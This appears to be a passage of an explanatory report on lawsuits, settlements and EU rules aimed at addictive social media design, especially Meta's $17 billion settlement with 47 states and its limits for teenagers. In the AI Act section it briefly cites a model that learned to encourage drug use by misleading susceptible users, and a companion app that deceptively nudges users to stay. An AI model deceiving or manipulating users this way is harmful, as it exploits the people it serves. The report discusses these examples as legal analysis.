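There is some experimental evidence that the individual features increase use. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner et al., 2025) found that people who turned autoplay off watched less per day and in shorter sessions. The study had only 76 participants, and Netflix is not a social network. The evidence on ranking is stronger. In the 2020 election study, Facebook users with a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform.

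### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over design, arguing that a company is responsible for autoplay even if it is not responsible for the videos. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 did not block the state's design claims against Meta. In August a federal judge ruled that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech, according to the digital marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

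New Mexico sued Meta under its consumer protection law. On 24 March, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience (Fortune, 2026). The state had accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about children's mental health, so the verdict concerned more than features that prolong use.

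The jury based the penalty on the number of violations, not on an estimate of the harm to children. It found 37,500 violations on the first count and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $187.5 million, according to the legal news service MLex. A similar finding on the second count doubled the total to $375 million.

The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. This was a bellwether case, an early trial that helps both sides judge how similar claims might turn out. MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports that the companies asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favour. The judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).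 Meta appealed in July and YouTube followed within days, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. Meta also said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict.

New Mexico also claimed that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. The judge decided this claim without the jury. On 6 August the court ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the nuisance, which brought the total in the state to $942 million. The court also limited accounts held by under-18s to 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, but because the limit is monthly, a teenager could still spend all of Saturday on Instagram.

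### The settlement with 47 states

The largest case opened in federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August, nearly three years after the states sued. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had put profits before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Adam Mosseri, who had announced Facebook's 2018 ranking change and now runs Instagram, defended its record. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts considered that unlikely if not impossible, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026).

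On 26 August, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The judge approved the agreement the same day. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Private individuals and school districts can still continue their own lawsuits.

Reports of the total range from $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land added up the payments in the agreement itself.

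| Payment | Guaranteed | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Ten yearly instalments | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion |
| The states' legal and investigation costs | $0.08 billion | None |
| Separate complaints about sharing Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion | None |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion |

Most of the remaining difference comes from Texas, which announced its own settlement of more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The guaranteed instalments are about $1.17 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

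Meta owes the conditional money only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept comparable limits on teenagers and the most profitable of them make comparable payments. Meta (2026) nevertheless called on TikTok and YouTube to join, saying that the protections would be truly effective only if they did. Meta also has a commercial reason to want this, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can move to TikTok, and Meta loses less business if TikTok has a limit too.

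The main terms for users under 18 are as follows.

| Term | What Meta has to do | What the term changes |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Stop access after two hours on Facebook and Instagram combined | Time |
| Night block | Stop access from midnight to 6 am | Time |
| Notifications | Mute most of them from 10 pm to 7 am and during school hours | Prompts to return |
| Pauses | Interrupt use after 60 and 90 minutes a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break | Unbroken use |
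| Autoplay | Offer an easily found off switch, which parents can lock | Unbroken use |
| Like counts | Hide them | Social comparison |
| Sensitive subjects | Interrupt repeated exposure to posts about subjects such as weight or emotional distress | What the ranking may show |
| Non-personalised feed | Offer a chronological feed of accounts the user follows | Whether ranking applies |

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) explains that only a parent can relax the two-hour daily limit or the night block. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the daily limit. Meta may not suggest them to a teenager who has just reached the limit, but PPC Land points out that the exemption gives Meta a reason to move teenagers towards longer videos.

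The limits also depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers. Meta has to check users' ages within a year, but commercial checking methods may wrongly classify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. Those teenagers could escape every limit without lying about anything.

An independent auditor, whom Meta and the states choose together, can examine internal data and must publish a summary of each final report. The pauses and the non-personalised feed are due by late December 2026, and the daily limit and night block by late February 2027, so nobody can yet say how well they work. The time limits last five years. If all three rivals join, the limits last ten years and tighten to one hour per app and a block from 10 pm to 7 am.

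Apart from those three rivals, the agreement counts a new service as a competitor if, among other conditions, it has at least five million American teenage users a month who average half an hour a day on it. It excludes services whose main function is an AI chatbot. The states can therefore obtain the stricter limits without getting chatbot companies to agree to anything. But a teenager whom Instagram has locked out can spend the rest of the evening with a companion app, and the agreement gives neither Meta nor the states any reason to prevent that. Restrictions on companion apps have to come from elsewhere, such as California's laws on companion chatbots.

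### What the settlement leaves the ranking to maximise

The agreement restricts what a ranked feed can do but lets Meta choose the score that the feed maximises. An invented example shows how a time limit affects an optimiser that maximises viewing time. Three teenagers would spend one, two and four hours a day on Instagram, and a more engaging feed would add half an hour to each total.

| Hours per day | First | Second | Third | Total |
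|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, ordinary feed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| No limit, more engaging feed | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Two-hour limit, ordinary feed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Two-hour limit, more engaging feed | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 |

The limit protects the heaviest user most. It also means the optimiser gains 0.5 hours from the more engaging feed instead of 1.5, so Meta has less reason to build one. But all of the remaining gain comes from the lightest user, whom the limit does not affect.

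A time limit also doesn't change what teenagers see before they reach it. The term on sensitive subjects does, because it applies to posts that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in large numbers. The ranking software may still look for whatever holds a user's attention, but Meta has to break up a long run of posts about dieting even if that is what the software finds.

Only the non-personalised feed removes the optimiser altogether, and it is optional. Meta has to offer it within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and then every 90 days, without favouring either answer, and parents can choose it for their children. About a quarter of the adults in the X experiment were already using the chronological feed, but teenagers may choose it more or less often. Making the non-personalised feed the default would probably have affected far more teenagers, because defaults strongly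 affect behaviour, as the organ-donor example showed.

### Evidence of compulsive use

People can use a service more than they want to without becoming ill, and the evidence for such overuse is stronger than the evidence on mental health. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) measured it in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some were offered money to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks, and they cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests part of their earlier use had been habit.

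The researchers gave other participants a tool for setting their own daily limits but did not pay them to use it. The tool reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16%. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such a tool. Using a model based on these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

That share depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiment did not separate the effects of ranking, autoplay and notifications. The experiment does give some reason to think that time limits can help people who want to cut down, but teenagers who don't want a limit may try to get round it.

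### The dispute over mental health

The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research and messages, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. The best-known findings are from company slides that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021. Among teenage girls who had felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. The other two-thirds said it made no difference or helped. The slides are good evidence that Meta knew some girls blamed Instagram, but the girls could have been wrong about what caused their feelings.

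Reuters reported in November 2025 on court filings that described a stronger kind of internal study at Meta. In a 2020 test, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and has said the study's method was flawed. One possible flaw is that participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better.

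Many researchers doubt that social media explains much of the decline in young people's mental health. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *The great rewiring* (2024), a review in Nature, that studies have mostly found no association between social media use and mental health, or small and mixed ones, and that young people who already have problems may use social media differently. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies also found too little evidence to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

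In *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health*, Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who believe social media is a major cause of the decline, replied that the analysis mixed breaks from social media of about a day, which may only produce withdrawal, with breaks of several weeks, which tend to help.

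Two larger studies provide better evidence of cause. Facebook reached American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, compares changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with others.

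Nearly all of this happened before Facebook introduced its News Feed, and all of it before the "like" button. The study therefore supports the claim that social networks can harm young people, but it counts against attributing all the harm to rankings that maximise engagement. It also gives some indirect support to the term on hiding like counts, which is aimed at social comparison.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports an experiment with about 35,000 people before the 2020 US election. The researchers paid some people to leave one of the platforms for six weeks and others to leave for only the first week. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the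 distribution to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority. If Instagram harmed 5% of its users by 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect, and did nothing to the rest, the average harm would be 0.04 standard deviations (0.05 × 0.8). The experiment found almost exactly that average, but a tiny effect on everyone would produce the same result.

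Neither study included many people under 18, who are the subject of the settlement. A Danish trial of 89 families with children, by Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024), asked 45 of the families to cut their recreational screen time to three hours a week per person for two weeks. The children's emotional and behavioural difficulties fell by about half a standard deviation compared with those of children in the other 44 families. But the parents rated their own children and knew which group they were in, and the trial restricted screens of every kind.

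Together, the experiments make it plausible that heavy use does some harm to at least some young people. They don't show how much of that harm comes from ranking or any other feature in the lawsuits. Florida has not joined the settlement. If Meta leaves its apps unchanged there, researchers could compare teenagers in Florida with those in other states, which may help to answer this, but they would need data from Meta. The company announced an independent research foundation with access to data from users who agree to share it, but PPC Land found no such commitment in the agreement.

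### Preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to do so, without having to trace one person's illness to that company's design. The DSA also requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user, so Europeans of all ages already have a right to something like the optional feed in the American settlement.

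The Commission has made three relevant preliminary findings in 2026.

| Date | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll |
| 10 July | Meta | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed |

A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can then reply or offer changes. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means. All three findings are still preliminary, and the Commission has not fined either company for addictive design. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and a fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion. For Meta, a fine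 of 6% of 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion, close to the guaranteed part of the American settlement.

The November finding deals most directly with how the feed ranks content. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. The Commission argues that this can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults, when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image.

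Russell's critics argued that a feed could produce such a loop just by showing people what they already click on, without learning to change them. The dispute matters less here because the DSA requires a platform to deal with the risk either way.

Dittmer (2026) says in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the finding closely matches research by Amnesty International. In one study, published in 2023, Amnesty and its partners set up automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds and watched videos about mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos in the feed were about mental health and potentially harmful. The study is good evidence of what the recommender shows users with this interest, but it doesn't measure how the videos affect real teenagers or how often real teenagers watch in the same way.

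### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only to systems that meet all five of its conditions.

| Element | Would a click-maximising recommender meet it? |
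|---|---|
| It is an AI system | Yes, if it learns from data; the legal definition lists recommendations among the outputs of AI |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Doubtful; putting likely clicks first is not deceptive in itself |
| Its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Possible but hard to prove; a rise in clicks is not enough |
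| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Often, if watching one more video counts |
| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Seldom for a single click; more plausible after long exposure to content about self-harm |

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 say the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if neither its developer nor the company using it intended this. That is broader than the Act's word "purposefully", which seems to require that somebody meant to manipulate people. The Act's introductory text says the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. But it says that common, lawful commercial practices such as ordinary advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

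Most of the cases so far would fail on at least one element. The clickbait headline is deceptive and gets people to click, but they lose only a little time. X's ranking changed some users' opinions, apparently through posts by activists, but the experiment did not show that it impaired anyone's ability to decide. A companion app that hints at something worth staying for can change a user's decision by deceiving them, but staying 82 seconds longer is not significant harm. The same reply might cause significant harm if a lonely and dependent user received it every night.

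The model that learned from simulated users to encourage drug use would be a much clearer breach if a company released it in Europe, because it misled users about a serious risk and picked out those likely to believe it.

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation. It requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm that has happened or is reasonably likely, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. This ban fits the complaints about teenagers better than the first. A regulator could argue that a recommender exploits a 13-year-old's age if it learns that children of that age cannot stop watching videos about extreme diets. The regulator would still have to show that the feed distorted the child's behaviour, and its evidence of harm would face the same objections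 as in the American cases.

An ordinary click-maximising recommender therefore probably does not break either ban, although one that targeted vulnerable children with dangerous content might. The bans apply to certain techniques and results, so a company may train a system to maximise clicks if it avoids those.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would turn the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member country and add nearly twenty specific obligations for digital services, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, so the text may change considerably before it becomes law.

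The proposal would ban dark patterns, including false claims that a product has almost sold out. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that it would also allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for cross-border abuses. It would require an off switch for addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026).

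Unlike the AI Act's approach, this one deals with the feature directly. A regulator could check whether an app has an off switch without proving that the feature had impaired anyone's judgement or caused significant harm. The proposal also has rules on AI agents that act on people's behalf. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but say it is still uncertain whether it would protect consumers well when such agents are involved.

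The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, cites the estimate and welcomes much of the proposal, but argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, a group that has campaigned for stronger rules.

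The experiment on digital addiction gives some support to both sides of this argument. People who received a tool for limiting their own use spent less time on the apps, so giving users control can help. But the researchers handed them the tool and showed them how to use it. An off switch in a settings menu would reach fewer people, and those who use an app compulsively may be among the least likely to look for it.
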